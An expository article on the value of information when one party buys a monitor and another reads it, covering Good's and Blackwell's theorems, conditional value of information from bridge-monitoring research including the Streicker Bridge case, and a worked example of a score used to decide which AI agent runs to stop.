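# Delegated monitoring: what a monitor is worth when one party buys it and another uses it

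## What a monitor is worth to someone who buys it and uses it alone

A monitor is a technology or procedure that produces a signal about something hidden. Strain gauges on a bridge produce readings that depend on damage nobody can see. A firm's accounts provide signals about its managers' conduct, and software that scores the behaviour of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human direction) provides signals about harm in the agent's work. Monitors cost money, so someone has to judge whether the signal is worth the price. The standard method, which comes from decision theory, is to estimate how well decisions will turn out with the signal and how well they would turn out without it. The difference is the value of information, or VoI.

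The textbook calculation assumes that one person pays for the monitor, reads the signal and lives with the result. Real arrangements often split these tasks. For example, a road authority may pay for the gauges on a bridge while a bridge manager decides when to close the lanes. Under this kind of delegated monitoring, the buyer and the user may have different goals or beliefs. The single-owner calculation still comes first because it defines the terms and provides a benchmark.

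### The elements of the calculation

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out what a decision maker must specify before the calculation can begin. The *state* is the relevant fact that the decision maker does not know, such as whether the bridge has a crack. The *prior* is the probability the decision maker gives to each state before looking. The *signal* is whatever the monitor shows, and the decision maker needs to estimate how likely each signal is in each state. Bayes' rule combines those likelihoods with the prior to give the *posterior*, the probability of each state given the signal. *Utility* is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for the decision maker. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by the probability of each state. When every outcome is either a loss or nothing, it is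 easier to count losses and choose the action with the smallest expected loss.

Raiffa and Schlaifer picture the whole problem as a game against chance with four moves. The decision maker chooses whether and how to look, chance picks the signal, the decision maker chooses an action, and chance picks the state. They solve it backwards. For each signal that might arrive, find the action with the highest expected utility under the posterior. Then average those best values over all the signals, and compare the average with the value of acting at once on the prior. In symbols:

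VoI = E[ max over actions of E(utility | signal) ] − max over actions of E(utility)

The first term is the expected payoff when the decision maker sees the signal and then chooses the best action for it. The second is the highest expected payoff from a single action chosen without the signal. Both are calculated before any signal arrives, so VoI measures the value of having the monitor, not the value of a particular reading.

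### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent and can stop any of the agent's runs before it affects the outside world. One run in five is harmful. The company loses $10,000 if it stops a harmless run and $160,000 if it lets a harmful one continue. Correct choices cost nothing.

| | Run is sound (probability 0.8) | Run is harmful (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 0 |
| Let it continue | 0 | 160 |

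With no monitor, stopping every run has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and letting every run continue has an expected loss of 0.2 × 160 = 32. Stopping is therefore the company's *default action*, the action it takes with no monitor. The *stop ratio* R expresses the same comparison as one number. It is the prior odds that all is well, multiplied by the loss from a needless stop and divided by the loss from a missed failure. A party stops by default whenever R is below 1, and here R = (0.8/0.2) × (10/160) = 0.25.

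The company now has a monitor that gives each run a score y between 0 and 1. Harmful runs tend to score high. The probability density of y is 2y for a harmful run and 2(1 − y) for a sound one. After a score of y, the odds that the run is harmful are the prior odds times y/(1 − y), and stopping it is better when y/(1 − y) exceeds R. The company therefore stops every run that scores above its *threshold* of R/(1 + R), which is 0.2. At that score the posterior probability of harm is 1/17, or about 6 per cent, the probability at which the two mistakes have equal expected cost.

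With this threshold the company misses 4 per cent of the harmful runs (0.2 squared) and stops 64 per cent of the sound ones (0.8 squared). The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.04 × 160 + 0.8 × 0.64 × 10 = 1.28 + 5.12 = 6.4. Without the monitor it was 8, so the VoI is 1.6.

All of that gain comes from the runs that score below 0.2, about 30 per cent of the total, because the score changes the company's decision only on those runs. Letting them continue saves 2.88 in needless stops and loses 1.28 in missed harm. A perfect monitor, one that always revealed the true state, would remove the whole loss of 8. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this ceiling the expected value of perfect information, and the score captures a fifth of it. They subtract the cost of looking from the VoI to get the net gain, so the company should pay up to 1.6 per run for the score. This assumes, as they state, that the price simply adds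 to the other losses.

The VoI can fall as the stakes rise. If a missed harmful run cost 1,000 instead of 160, the same monitor would be worth only about 0.3, because the company would stop nearly everything whatever the score. If a miss cost 40, R would equal 1, the company would have no preference between its two actions beforehand, and the monitor would be worth 4. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) proves more generally that information influences choices most, and is worth most, when it breaks a tie between actions that looked equally good.

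### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision maker

A decision maker who receives a signal at no cost can always ignore it and take the default action, so having the signal should never leave them worse off. The running example shows how the proof makes this argument exact. We can sort the scores into those below 0.2 and those above, and write down what each combination of score and action contributes to the company's expected loss.

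| Score | Stop | Let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 2.88 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 or above | 5.12 | 30.72 |
| All scores | 8 | 32 |

Without the monitor, the company has to choose a whole column, and the better column costs 8. With the monitor, it can choose a cell in each row, and the cheapest cells add up to 6.4. Choosing row by row can never cost more than choosing a column, because the company can still pick the same column in every row. This holds for any number of rows and columns.

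I. J. Good published the best-known version in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the note step by step. Good was answering A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. His lemma generalizes the table. For any function of actions and signals, the sum of each signal's largest value is at least as great as the largest sum for any single action. Raiffa and Schlaifer's definitions give the same result one signal at a time. They define the gain from a signal as the expected utility of the best action after it minus that of the default action, both under the posterior. The best action has at least as high an expected utility as the default, so neither the gain from any signal nor the average gain can be negative.

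Several people found the result independently. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved it in a short note that was published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell also names the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who gave a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage, who gave his own proof in 1954.

Free information can be worth nothing. De Lara and Gossner show that the VoI is zero exactly when some action that was best beforehand remains best after every signal that can occur. Suppose the supplier replaces the score with a flag that goes up when the score exceeds 0.5. The flag is informative, since it goes up on 75 per cent of harmful runs and only 25 per cent of sound ones. But when it stays down, the probability of harm falls only to about 7.7 per cent, which is still above the company's break-even point of 1/17 (about 5.9 per cent). The company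 therefore stops the run whether or not the flag goes up, so the flag is worth nothing to it.

### Ranking one monitor against another

The flag is worthless to this company, but to a company that loses 40 from a missed harmful run it is worth 4, as much as the full score. So which of two monitors is better seems to depend on the company using them. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) worked out when the ranking is the same for every company. Blackwell used the statistician's word "experiment" for any source of signals, and he compared experiments in two ways.

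One way to compare experiments is by the decisions they support. An experiment is *more informative* than another if, whatever actions are available, the decision maker can use it to achieve every pattern of expected losses across the states that the other experiment allows. The other comparison doesn't involve decisions. An experiment is *sufficient* for another if someone who has its result could generate the other's result by a fixed procedure, which may involve chance but needs no further knowledge of the state. The full score is sufficient for the flag because anyone who has the score can work out whether the flag would be up. The score is also sufficient for a copy of itself with random noise added, because anyone who has the score can add the noise.

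Blackwell proved that if one experiment is sufficient for another, it is also more informative. In 1951 he could prove the converse only for problems with two states, which covers the sound and harmful runs of the example. Others then proved the equivalence for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended it to any number. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the result in terms of expected utility. Every decision maker who follows Bayes' rule does at least as well with one signal as with another if and only if adding randomness to the first could produce the second.

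A lone decision maker never loses by getting a monitor, whatever their costs and prior. Blackwell's theorem extends this result to swapping a monitor for one that ranks higher in Blackwell's order.

Many pairs of monitors, however, cannot be ranked. When there are two states, one monitor is better in Blackwell's order only if, for every rate of false alarms on sound runs, it allows a miss rate on harmful runs at least as low as the other's. One pair that cannot be ranked is the score and a tripwire that goes off on half of the harmful runs and never on a sound one. The score is worth 1.6 to the company that loses 160 from a miss, but the tripwire is worth nothing to it, because half of the harmful runs still get past the tripwire and the company goes on stopping every run that does not set it off. A company that loses only 20 from a miss would let runs continue by default, and for it the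 tripwire is worth 2 and the score about 1.3. Which monitor is better therefore depends on how much the company loses from a miss. Accountants have met the same limit. *The role of management as a user of accounting information* (Eierle and Schultze, 2013) cites Joel Demski's 1973 argument that no accounting system is best for everyone it affects, because its users have different decisions to make and different preferences.

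The same monitor can be worth more to one person than to another. De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, asks when one decision maker values every source of information at least as much as another does. Adding a second decision with its own utility always raises the value of information, but adding options to the same decision may not. For example, a diner in an unknown restaurant who chooses both a starter and a dessert values information about the restaurant more than a diner who chooses only a starter. A diner who may have either a starter or a dessert, but not both, does not necessarily value it more.

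### What the result takes for granted

Four conditions sit behind the claim that the VoI is never negative, and each can fail in practice.

The proof that the value of information (VoI) cannot be negative assumes a single decision maker. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's version, the gain on each signal cannot be negative because the decision maker uses the same utility function to choose the action and to measure the result. If a user chooses the action with one utility function and a purchaser measures the result with another, the VoI to the purchaser can be negative.

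The decision maker must also plan with the same probabilities that he or she later updates by Bayes' rule, and then act on the resulting posteriors. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) relaxes this requirement somewhat by extending Good's argument to uncertain evidence, which shifts some probabilities without making the decision maker certain of anything.

The argument holds only if no outside constraint prevents the decision maker from ignoring the signal. If a regulation required the company in the example to use the score and to stop runs only when it is above 0.5, the company's expected loss would be 10, which is 2 more than with no monitor.

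Finally, looking must not change what the decision maker is looking at, and nobody else may react to it. A load test that weakens the bridge breaks this condition, and so does an employee who behaves differently on learning of the cameras. "Free" also has to mean free of every drawback that the decision maker cares about, including delay. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion plainly false as a general claim and attributes this to the presuppositions of the proof. His objection is fair against the slogan that more information is always better, but the theorem still holds in cases that meet its conditions. A company that privately reads a score on its own software and decides for itself comes close to meeting them.

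### Three roles and two sources of value

In practice, most of the trouble starts when several parties are involved. Economists' standard model for this is the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal engages an agent, human or not, to act on its behalf, and the agent has interests of its own. *Moral hazard* arises when the principal cannot directly observe the agent's effort or conduct, so the agent can slacken or take risks in ways that harm the principal. A monitor is an obvious remedy, but it introduces another division of labour.

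Monitoring involves up to three roles. The *purchaser* decides whether to pay for the monitor. The *user* sees the signal and chooses the action. The *watched party* is the person, firm or system whose conduct the monitor observes. One party can hold more than one role. When a taxi firm pays for a speedometer, for example, the driver is both the user and the watched party. A role can also be empty. Gauges on a cracked bridge have no watched party, because the bridge has no conduct and the gauges don't affect how fast the crack grows.

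A monitor that watches another party can create value in two ways. It can guide an action, as the score does when it leads the company to let a low-scoring run continue, or it can change what the watched party does. *Experimental research in Management accounting* (2018), a survey of that field, calls these the decision-facilitating and decision-influencing roles of information, terms it takes from work by Joel Demski and Gerald Feltham in 1976. The VoI formula counts only the decision-facilitating role because it holds the probabilities of the states fixed.

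The influencing role can still be large. Suppose the monitor's mere presence cuts the agent's share of harmful runs in the example from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The company could then let every run continue without reading the score, at an expected loss of 0.02 × 160 = 3.2. This would be 4.8 less than before, a reduction three times the VoI of the score.

The same instrument may serve one role well and the other badly. Eierle and Schultze imagine a principal who wants a hired driver to slow down and sets the speedometer to read 20 per cent too high. The driver sees 120 kilometres an hour while doing 100, and slows down. But the driver also needs the true speed to take a bend safely or estimate the time of arrival, and the false reading makes both harder. They use the example to criticise accounting standard setters, who treat providing information for investors' decisions and providing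 information for holding managers to account as compatible aims. The example is a thought experiment and does not measure how often the two roles conflict, but it shows why a buyer has to know which one it is paying for.

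## The conditional value of information

A monitor affects decisions only through the person who reads it, so when someone else will read it and act on it, the buyer has to predict what that person will do and what it will cost her. Engineers in structural health monitoring (SHM), who use permanent sensors to track the condition of bridges and other structures, have developed a method for this. Bolognani, Verzobio and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the benefit of SHM*, call the buyer the owner and the user the manager. The owner decides whether to install the sensors, and the manager reads them and decides whether to close the bridge. The *conditional value of information* (VoI) is what the monitor is worth to the owner, given that the manager will choose the action. The *unconditional VoI* is what it would be worth to her if she made both decisions herself.

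### How the calculation works

The owner starts with the case with no monitor. She uses the manager's utility function to work out his default action, because he chooses the action. She then calculates the expected utility of that action using her own utility function, because she decides whether to pay for the monitor.

Next she supposes that the monitor is in place. For each signal that might arrive, she works out the action that is best for the manager under the posterior, and again scores it with her own utility. She averages those scores over all the signals, weighting each by its probability. The conditional VoI is this average minus her score for the manager's default:

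a(y) = the action that maximizes E(manager's utility | signal y)

a₀ = the action that maximizes E(manager's utility)

Conditional VoI = E[ owner's utility from a(y) ] − E[ owner's utility from a₀ ]

If the two utility functions are the same, this reduces to the ordinary VoI formula. If they differ, the manager's utility is used only to determine his actions. The owner therefore needs to know what he would do without the monitor and which signals would make him do something else, but not how he feels about every outcome.

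Bolognani and colleagues list four reasons why two rational people might act differently on the same reading. The two may start from different priors, interpret the reading differently, expect different consequences from the same action, or weigh those consequences differently. Bolognani and colleagues study only the last of these and assume that owner and manager agree about everything else. They argue that an owner with many structures is likely to be *risk neutral*, meaning that she cares only about the average loss, because one bridge is a small part of her total stock. A manager who answers for a single bridge is likely to be *risk averse*, meaning that a large loss counts for more than its size in dollars. This is plausible, but the paper contains no data on real owners and managers.

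The AI agent example illustrates the formula. The company counts a needless stop as a loss of 10 (in thousands of dollars) and a missed harmful run as a loss of 160. When the company decides which runs to stop, using the score cuts its expected loss from 8 to 6.4. Suppose the company still pays for the score, but a contractor decides which runs to stop.

A very cautious contractor might count a missed harmful run as a loss of 360 and a needless stop as a loss of 10. Like the company, this contractor would stop every run if it had no score. With the score, it stops every run above 0.1, while the company would stop only those above 0.2. The company then loses 0.32 from missed harm and 6.48 from needless stops, a total of 6.8. It would lose 8 if every run were stopped, so the conditional VoI is 8 − 6.8 = 1.2, compared with 1.6 if the company used the score itself.

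Suppose the contractor is eager to finish runs, and assigns a loss of 15 to a needless stop and only 40 to a missed harmful run. Without the score, the contractor lets every run continue, and the company's expected loss is 32. With the score, the contractor stops runs that score above 0.6, and the company's expected loss falls to 12.8. The conditional VoI is therefore 19.2, twelve times what the score would be worth to the company acting alone.

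### Why the value can rise or fall

The owner's expected utility is never higher when a manager with different preferences chooses the action than when she chooses it herself, with or without the monitor. After any signal, the manager takes either the action the owner would have taken or one the owner considers no better. The same is true of the default action.

The VoI, however, is the difference between those two levels, and delegation can lower one of them more than the other. We can write the relationship as follows:

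Conditional VoI = unconditional VoI + extra loss from the user's default − disagreement loss

The extra loss from the user's default is what the purchaser loses without a monitor because the user's default is not the one she would have chosen. This loss adds to the monitor's value because a monitor can recover some of it. The *disagreement loss* is what she loses with the monitor when the user responds to a signal differently than she would have, and it reduces the monitor's value.

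The sum is 1.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 1.2 for the cautious contractor and 1.6 + 24 − 6.4 = 19.2 for the eager one. The company is still much worse off with the eager contractor, since it loses 12.8 per run, compared with 6.4 if it used the score itself. A high conditional VoI may therefore mean only that the user would do badly without the monitor.

When purchaser and user have the same default, the middle term is zero and the conditional VoI cannot exceed the unconditional one. Bolognani and colleagues state this condition explicitly, but Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) later omit it in *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring* when they conclude that a separate manager never increases the VoI. Their derivation assumes that owner and manager agree on the default, and the example of the eager contractor shows that the conclusion fails without that assumption.

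### The Streicker Bridge case

Bolognani and colleagues apply the formula to the Streicker Bridge, a footbridge on the Princeton University campus whose main span crosses a busy public road. Princeton researchers fitted the bridge with fibre-optic strain sensors. The owner and the manager are fictional. Tonelli, Verzobio and colleagues (2018) present the same model and results in *The conditional Value of Information of SHM*, with different names for the two characters.

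In the story, a truck hits the steel arch that supports the deck. The bridge is then either sound, perhaps with minor damage, or badly damaged but still standing. The manager can leave the bridge open or close both it and the road for a month for an inspection by engineers. The costs come from earlier estimates by Branko Glisic and Sigrid Adriaenssens.

| | Bridge is sound | Bridge is damaged |
|---|---|---|
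| Leave it open | $0 | $881,600 |
| Close it for a month | $139,800 | $139,800 |

The signal is the change in strain at one sensor under the middle of the main span, in microstrain (millionths of the original length). If the bridge is sound, the manager expects a change near zero, with some fluctuation from temperature and the slow deformation of the concrete. The model represents this as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 300. If the bridge is damaged, the distribution has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 600. The two distributions overlap a good deal, so a reading of 300 could come from a sound or a damaged bridge.

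The owner is risk neutral and prefers to close the bridge when the probability of damage exceeds 139,800/881,600, or about 16 per cent. The manager in the main case is risk averse. His utility function gives a loss of z million dollars a weight of (e^(1.425z) − 1)/1.425. This is almost the same as the owner's weight for small losses but grows faster, and the coefficient 1.425 was chosen so that he counts the failure cost at twice its dollar value. In units that match thousands of dollars when losses are small, he gives a failure a weight of 1,762.9 and a closure a weight of 154.9, so he closes the bridge when the probability of damage exceeds about 9 per cent.

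The table gives results for three combinations of prior and manager. Values are in thousands of dollars. The paper doesn't print the thresholds for the 10 per cent case or the unconditional VoI for the 55 per cent case, but both can be calculated from its inputs.

| Prior probability of damage | 30% | 10% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's attitude to risk | Averse | Averse | Seeking |
| Owner's default | Close | Leave open | Close |
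| Manager's default | Close | Close | Close |
| Owner would close above (microstrain) | 310 | about 526 | 70 |
| Manager closes above (microstrain) | 170 | about 426 | 423 |
| Unconditional VoI to the owner | 55.2 | 53.2 | about 12.5 |
| Conditional VoI to the owner | 51.3 | 103.7 | −10.6 |

#### At 30 per cent, a cautious manager costs the owner a little

With a 30 per cent prior, the owner and the manager would both close the bridge if they had no sensor, and the owner's expected loss would be 139.8. If she read the sensor herself, her expected loss would fall to 84.6, so the unconditional VoI is 55.2. If the manager read it instead, the owner's expected loss would be 88.5, so the conditional VoI is 51.3.

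The gap comes from the roughly 11 per cent of readings between 170 and 310, where the manager closes the bridge and she would leave it open. Closing on those readings adds about 15.0 to her expected loss and avoids about 11.1 in expected failure costs, which leaves a disagreement loss of about 3.9. Some of his extra closures are unnecessary, but others close a damaged bridge that she would have left open, so the monitor keeps most of its value.

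#### At 10 per cent, the monitor corrects a default the owner dislikes

When the prior falls to 10 per cent, the owner without a sensor would leave the bridge open, at an expected loss of 88.2. The manager would still close it, because by his weights the expected loss is 176.3 if it stays open and 154.9 if it closes. Closing it gives the owner an expected loss of 139.8, which is 51.6 more than if it stayed open.

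With the sensor, the manager closes the bridge only for readings above about 426. He leaves it open on roughly 85 per cent of readings, and the owner's expected loss falls to about 36. If she used the sensor herself, her expected loss would be almost the same, at 35. Without the sensor, her expected loss is much higher when he decides than when she does, so the sensor is worth $103,700 to her in his hands and $53,200 in her own.

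She may be able to get about half of that gain without buying anything. If she could instruct the manager to leave the bridge open unless he had evidence of damage, she would save the $51,600 at once, and the sensor would then add only about $52,000. The right price limit is $103,700 only if she has to accept the manager's default.

#### At 55 per cent, a risk-seeking manager makes the monitor harmful

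In the last result, both the manager and the prior are different. The manager is now *risk seeking*, so a large loss counts for less than its size in dollars, and the probability of damage is 55 per cent. Without a sensor, both the owner and the manager would close the bridge. The owner prefers closing it by a wide margin, since leaving it open would cost her 484.9 on average. The manager prefers closing it only slightly, with an expected loss of 100.7 from closing it and 108.7 from leaving it open.

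Because his preference is weak, a moderately reassuring reading can change it. He leaves the bridge open for any reading up to 423, while the owner would close it above 70. About a fifth of readings lie between those thresholds, and the bridge is damaged in roughly 28 per cent of those cases. The disagreement loss is about 23.1, more than the 12.5 that the sensor would be worth to the owner if she used it herself. Her expected loss is 150.4 with the monitor and 139.8 without it, so the conditional VoI is −10.6. Bolognani and colleagues interpret this as the amount she would pay to stop the manager from using the monitor. In general, whether the conditional VoI is negative depends on how far apart the two thresholds are and on the distributions of the signal.

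This result depends heavily on the manager's default. The utilities in the paper imply that without the monitor he closes the bridge only if the probability of damage is above about 51 per cent. (These utilities fit a risk coefficient of about 5 per million dollars, which Tonelli and colleagues use, better than the printed 5.234.) If the prior were 50 per cent, he would leave the bridge open, and the owner's expected loss would be $440,800 without the monitor. With it, her loss would be about $142,000, so the conditional VoI would be close to +$300,000.

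A conference paper by the same group, *Quantifying the benefit of SHM* (Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019), makes an error on this point. It sets the prior probability of damage at 50 per cent and reports a negative conditional VoI when the manager is risk-seeking. But it also reports that, without the monitor, he closes the bridge only when the probability of damage is at least 53 per cent. By these figures, he would leave the bridge open, and the monitor would be worth nearly $300,000 to the owner. The value is negative only if we assume that he closes it. For a purchaser, an error about what the user does without the monitor can matter more than an error about how he interprets it.

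### A slip in the manager's own figures

Both 2018 papers also report what the monitor would be worth to the risk-averse manager if he made every decision himself. With a 30 per cent prior, they give his expected utility as −88.5 with the monitor and −154.9 without it, a VoI of 66.4. The −88.5 appears to be a mistake, because it is also the owner's expected utility when the manager uses the monitor.

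We can check this from the inputs. With a threshold of 170, the manager closes the bridge on about 47.5 per cent of readings and leaves it open while damaged on about 2.5 per cent. With the owner's weights, the expected loss is 0.475 × 139.8 + 0.025 × 881.6, or about 88.5. With the manager's weights, it is 0.475 × 154.9 + 0.025 × 1,762.9, or about 117.6 before rounding the probabilities. His own VoI is therefore about 37, not 66.

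The slip leaves the owner's three results unchanged, since the manager's utility affects them only through the actions he chooses. But it could mislead anyone who compares the two parties. In the printed figures, the monitor is worth more to the cautious manager (66.4) than to the owner (55.2), and the corrected figures reverse the order. Even the corrected comparison needs care because, as Bolognani and colleagues point out, the manager's VoI is in units of his own utility, not money.

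### What the case can and cannot support

The bridge and its sensors are real, but the priors, utility functions and strain distributions are assumptions. Nobody observed a damaged Streicker Bridge or an actual manager deciding whether to close it. The case illustrates the formula by showing that simple, consistent assumptions can produce a conditional VoI above the unconditional one, or one below zero. It cannot show how often either happens.

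Some of the simplifications also affect the figures. A damaged bridge is described as having a chance of collapse, but the cost table applies the full failure cost whenever a damaged bridge stays open. If some damaged bridges would survive the month, leaving the bridge open is less costly than the model assumes, and both thresholds should be higher. The model also covers only one reading after one accident, whereas a real manager could usually check again.

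Using no information at all as the baseline is a further problem. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) argues that a VoI measured this way is not very informative for owners and operators, because they normally have visual inspections. It proposes comparing the expected cost under inspections alone with the expected cost under inspections and continuous monitoring. To make this comparison when monitoring is delegated, the owner would have to predict how the manager responds to inspection reports as well as to the sensor. For example, an inspection could remove much of the $103,700 in the 10 per cent case if a clean report were enough to persuade him to leave the bridge open.

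Searches found no field test of the conditional VoI. The later papers by Verzobio and colleagues return to the Streicker Bridge and the same two fictional characters. Other work addresses the value of monitoring in general. In *Implementation of Decision Analysis on a Structural Health Monitoring System*, for instance, Del Pozo, Svendsen and Øiseth calculate the VoI on a bridge benchmark from the output of a damage classifier. But even the ordinary VoI has had little use in this field. *Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems* (2024), a position paper by specialists in monitoring, risk and maintenance, reports only a few recent efforts to explore it formally and calls for practical use cases.

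To apply the formula to a real bridge, the owner would need evidence about the manager's likely decisions. Verzobio and colleagues (2021) suggest that an analyst could in principle elicit a manager's appetite for risk by asking which risks they would accept. Records of past closures could also provide this evidence, if they included what the manager knew at the time. In either case, the owner would need to learn the manager's default as well as the threshold, because the manager's behaviour without the sensor accounts for the largest differences in the Streicker results.

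## When monitoring has negative value for the purchaser

The bridge sensor had negative value for the owner, given one particular manager and prior. For problems with two states and two actions, Verzobio and colleagues show how a purchaser can tell in advance which users will make a monitor harmful to her. In their model, the purchaser and the user share a prior and interpret the signal the same way, so they disagree only because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Without a monitor, both would choose the cautious action, such as closing the bridge or stopping the run.

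### The condition for a negative value

Let h be the prior probability of harm, M the purchaser's loss from a missed failure, and S her loss from a needless stop. Her stop ratio is R = (1 − h)S / (hM). The *likelihood ratio* g(y) is the probability density of the signal y when there is harm, divided by its density when there is none. A higher signal is stronger evidence of harm, so g rises with y.

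After a signal of y, continuing has an expected loss proportional to h × M × p(y | harm), and stopping has one proportional to (1 − h) × S × p(y | sound). The purchaser's threshold t is the signal at which these losses are equal, so g(t) = R. The user's threshold t\* is the signal at which g(t\*) = R\*, where R\* is the stop ratio calculated from the user's losses.

Without the monitor, the user would stop the activity every time. With it, the user lets the activity continue whenever the signal is below t\*, so only those signals change the outcome. On them, the purchaser avoids some needless stops and suffers some missed failures:

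Conditional VoI = (1 − h) × S × F(t\* | sound) − h × M × F(t\* | harm)

F(t\* | sound) is the share of sound cases that produce a signal below t\*, and F(t\* | harm) is the same share for harmful cases. If we write G(t\*) for F(t\* | harm) / F(t\* | sound), the value is zero when G(t\*) = R and negative when G(t\*) is greater than R. Since g converts a threshold into a stop ratio, Verzobio and colleagues can state the condition in terms of the user's preferences:

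The value is negative when R\* > g(G⁻¹(R))

g is a marginal value and G is an average. The purchaser would want the user to begin stopping runs at the signal where g equals R, because continuing is no longer worthwhile there. But the monitor's total value to the purchaser reaches zero only later, when the losses on signals beyond that point cancel the gains on signals before it. A user can therefore be somewhat less cautious than the purchaser without making the monitor harmful.

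In the AI agent example, g(y) = y/(1 − y), G(y) = y/(2 − y) and the company's R is 0.25. The company's own threshold is 0.2. The score's value to the company reaches zero when the user's threshold is 0.4, which corresponds to a user stop ratio R\* of 2/3. The value is negative if R\* is above 2/3 and the user still stops every run by default, which requires R\* to be below 1.

Verzobio and colleagues assume the upper limit at the start but leave it out of the final condition, and the omission matters. In their family of cases, the signal has density (n + 1)yⁿ under harm and (n + 1)(1 − yⁿ)/n when there is no harm. The AI agent example is the case n = 1, and the two distributions overlap less as n grows. The value reaches zero when the user's threshold is 2 times the purchaser's for n = 1, 1.73 times for n = 2 and 1.50 times for n = 4. Although this multiple falls as the monitor gets sharper,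 the stop ratio at which the value reaches zero, R\* = R(n + 1)/(1 − R), rises with n. For R = 0.25 it is already 1 when n = 2, so with n = 2 or more, no user who stops by default can make the monitor harmful to this company.

By the same formula, negative value is less of a concern for a purchaser who is nearly indifferent between her two actions. With the company's score, a user who shares the company's default can make the value negative only if the company's R is below 1/3. A purchaser with a higher R gains more from the runs that the user rightly lets through than she loses from their disagreement.

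### The disagreement loss as an area

We can also see the result by plotting, for each score y, how much the company gains when the user lets the run continue instead of stopping it, multiplied by the probability density of that score. In the example this is 8 × 2(1 − y) − 32 × 2y, or 16 − 80y, a straight line that starts at 16, crosses zero at the company's threshold of 0.2 and keeps falling.

The conditional VoI is the area between this line and the horizontal axis, from zero up to the user's threshold, with any area below the axis counted as negative. If the user's threshold is also 0.2, the area is a triangle with a base of 0.2 and a height of 16, which gives the unconditional VoI of 1.6. If the threshold is higher, a second triangle opens below the axis. Its area is the disagreement loss, 40(t\* − 0.2)². The value to the company is therefore

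1.6 − 40(t\* − 0.2)² = 16t\* − 40t\*²

for any user who stops by default. The disagreement loss grows with the square of the gap between the thresholds, so a small gap costs little. A threshold that is 0.05 too high costs the company 0.1 per run, and one that is 0.2 too high costs 1.6, the whole value of the monitor.

A user with a threshold below 0.2 also causes a disagreement loss, because part of the upper triangle is missing. (Verzobio and colleagues use "loss for disagreement" only for the area below the axis.) But this loss cannot exceed 1.6, because the threshold cannot fall below zero. The most cautious possible user, with a threshold of zero, stops every run whatever the score, so the monitor is worth nothing to the company.

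### Three users of the same score

Suppose the company can give the score to one of three teams. Its safety team assigns twice the loss that the company does to a missed harmful run. Its operations team agrees with the company about missed harm but loses $30,000 from a needless stop, because stopped runs disrupt its schedule. Its sales team loses $50,000 from a needless stop.

| | Safety team | Operations team | Sales team |
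|---|---|---|---|
| Team's loss from a needless stop | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Team's loss from a missed harmful run | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| Stop ratio R\* | 0.125 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Action with no score | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| Threshold | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Company's loss without the score | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Company's loss with the score | 6.72 | 8.49 | 11.46 |
| Value of the score to the company | 1.28 | −0.49 | 20.54 |

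The safety team stops more runs than the company would like, but with the score it releases some that it would otherwise have stopped. Without the score, the operations team would stop every run, which suits the company fairly well. With the score, it releases every run below 0.43, including many that the company thinks too dangerous. The company would be better off by $490 per run if the operations team never saw the score, even if the score were free.

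The sales team is even less cautious, but the score is worth $20,540 per run to the company when this team uses it. Without the score, the team would let every run continue, at an expected loss to the company of 32. With it, the team stops the runs that look worst. The disagreement loss is about 5.1, larger than with the operations team, but the score also corrects the sales team's default, which costs the company 24 more than the company's own default would.

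With missed harm at 160, the score has negative value to the company if the team's loss from a needless stop is between about 26.7 and 40. The value jumps from close to −2 just below 40 to close to 22 just above it. The company's loss with the score is about 10 on both sides, so the jump comes entirely from a change in what the team would do without the score.

A company unsure whether it faced the operations team or the sales team could weight the two values by their probabilities. If it gave the sales team even a 3 per cent chance, the expected value of a free score would be positive. This calculation applies only to the decision to buy the score. If the company could choose the team, it would choose the safety team, even though the score is worth far more when the sales team uses it.

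### The bridge with a milder manager

Closing the Streicker Bridge costs $139,800 whether or not it is damaged, so even the right decision can be expensive. The condition still works if we count only the differences between outcomes. For example, a missed failure costs the owner $741,800 more than closing the damaged bridge would have. The manager in Verzobio and colleagues is risk-seeking, but less so than the one in the 2018 calculations. He counts a failure as a loss of 306.9 and a closure as a loss of 113.9, so without the sensor he closes the bridge if the probability of damage is above about 37 per cent.

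With this manager, the reported value for the owner is negative when the prior probability of damage is between 0.58 and 0.87, although the inputs put the lower end nearer 0.56. The case examined in detail has a prior of 0.65. The owner would close the bridge for readings above −84 microstrain, but the manager closes it only above 247. Almost a fifth of readings fall between those thresholds, and the bridge is damaged in about 24 per cent of those cases. This is above the owner's break-even probability of 16 per cent, so she would rather close the bridge.

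The disagreement loss in this case is about $14,000. If the owner used the sensor herself, it would be worth less than $3,000 to her, because at this prior very few readings would lead her to keep the bridge open. The conditional VoI is −$11,610.

The negative range ends near 0.87 for a different reason. Readings from a damaged bridge are so widely spread in this model that no reading can reduce the odds of damage by more than a factor of about 13. Once the prior passes roughly 0.88, the manager wants to close the bridge even after the most reassuring reading, so the sensor has no effect on the decision and its value is zero.

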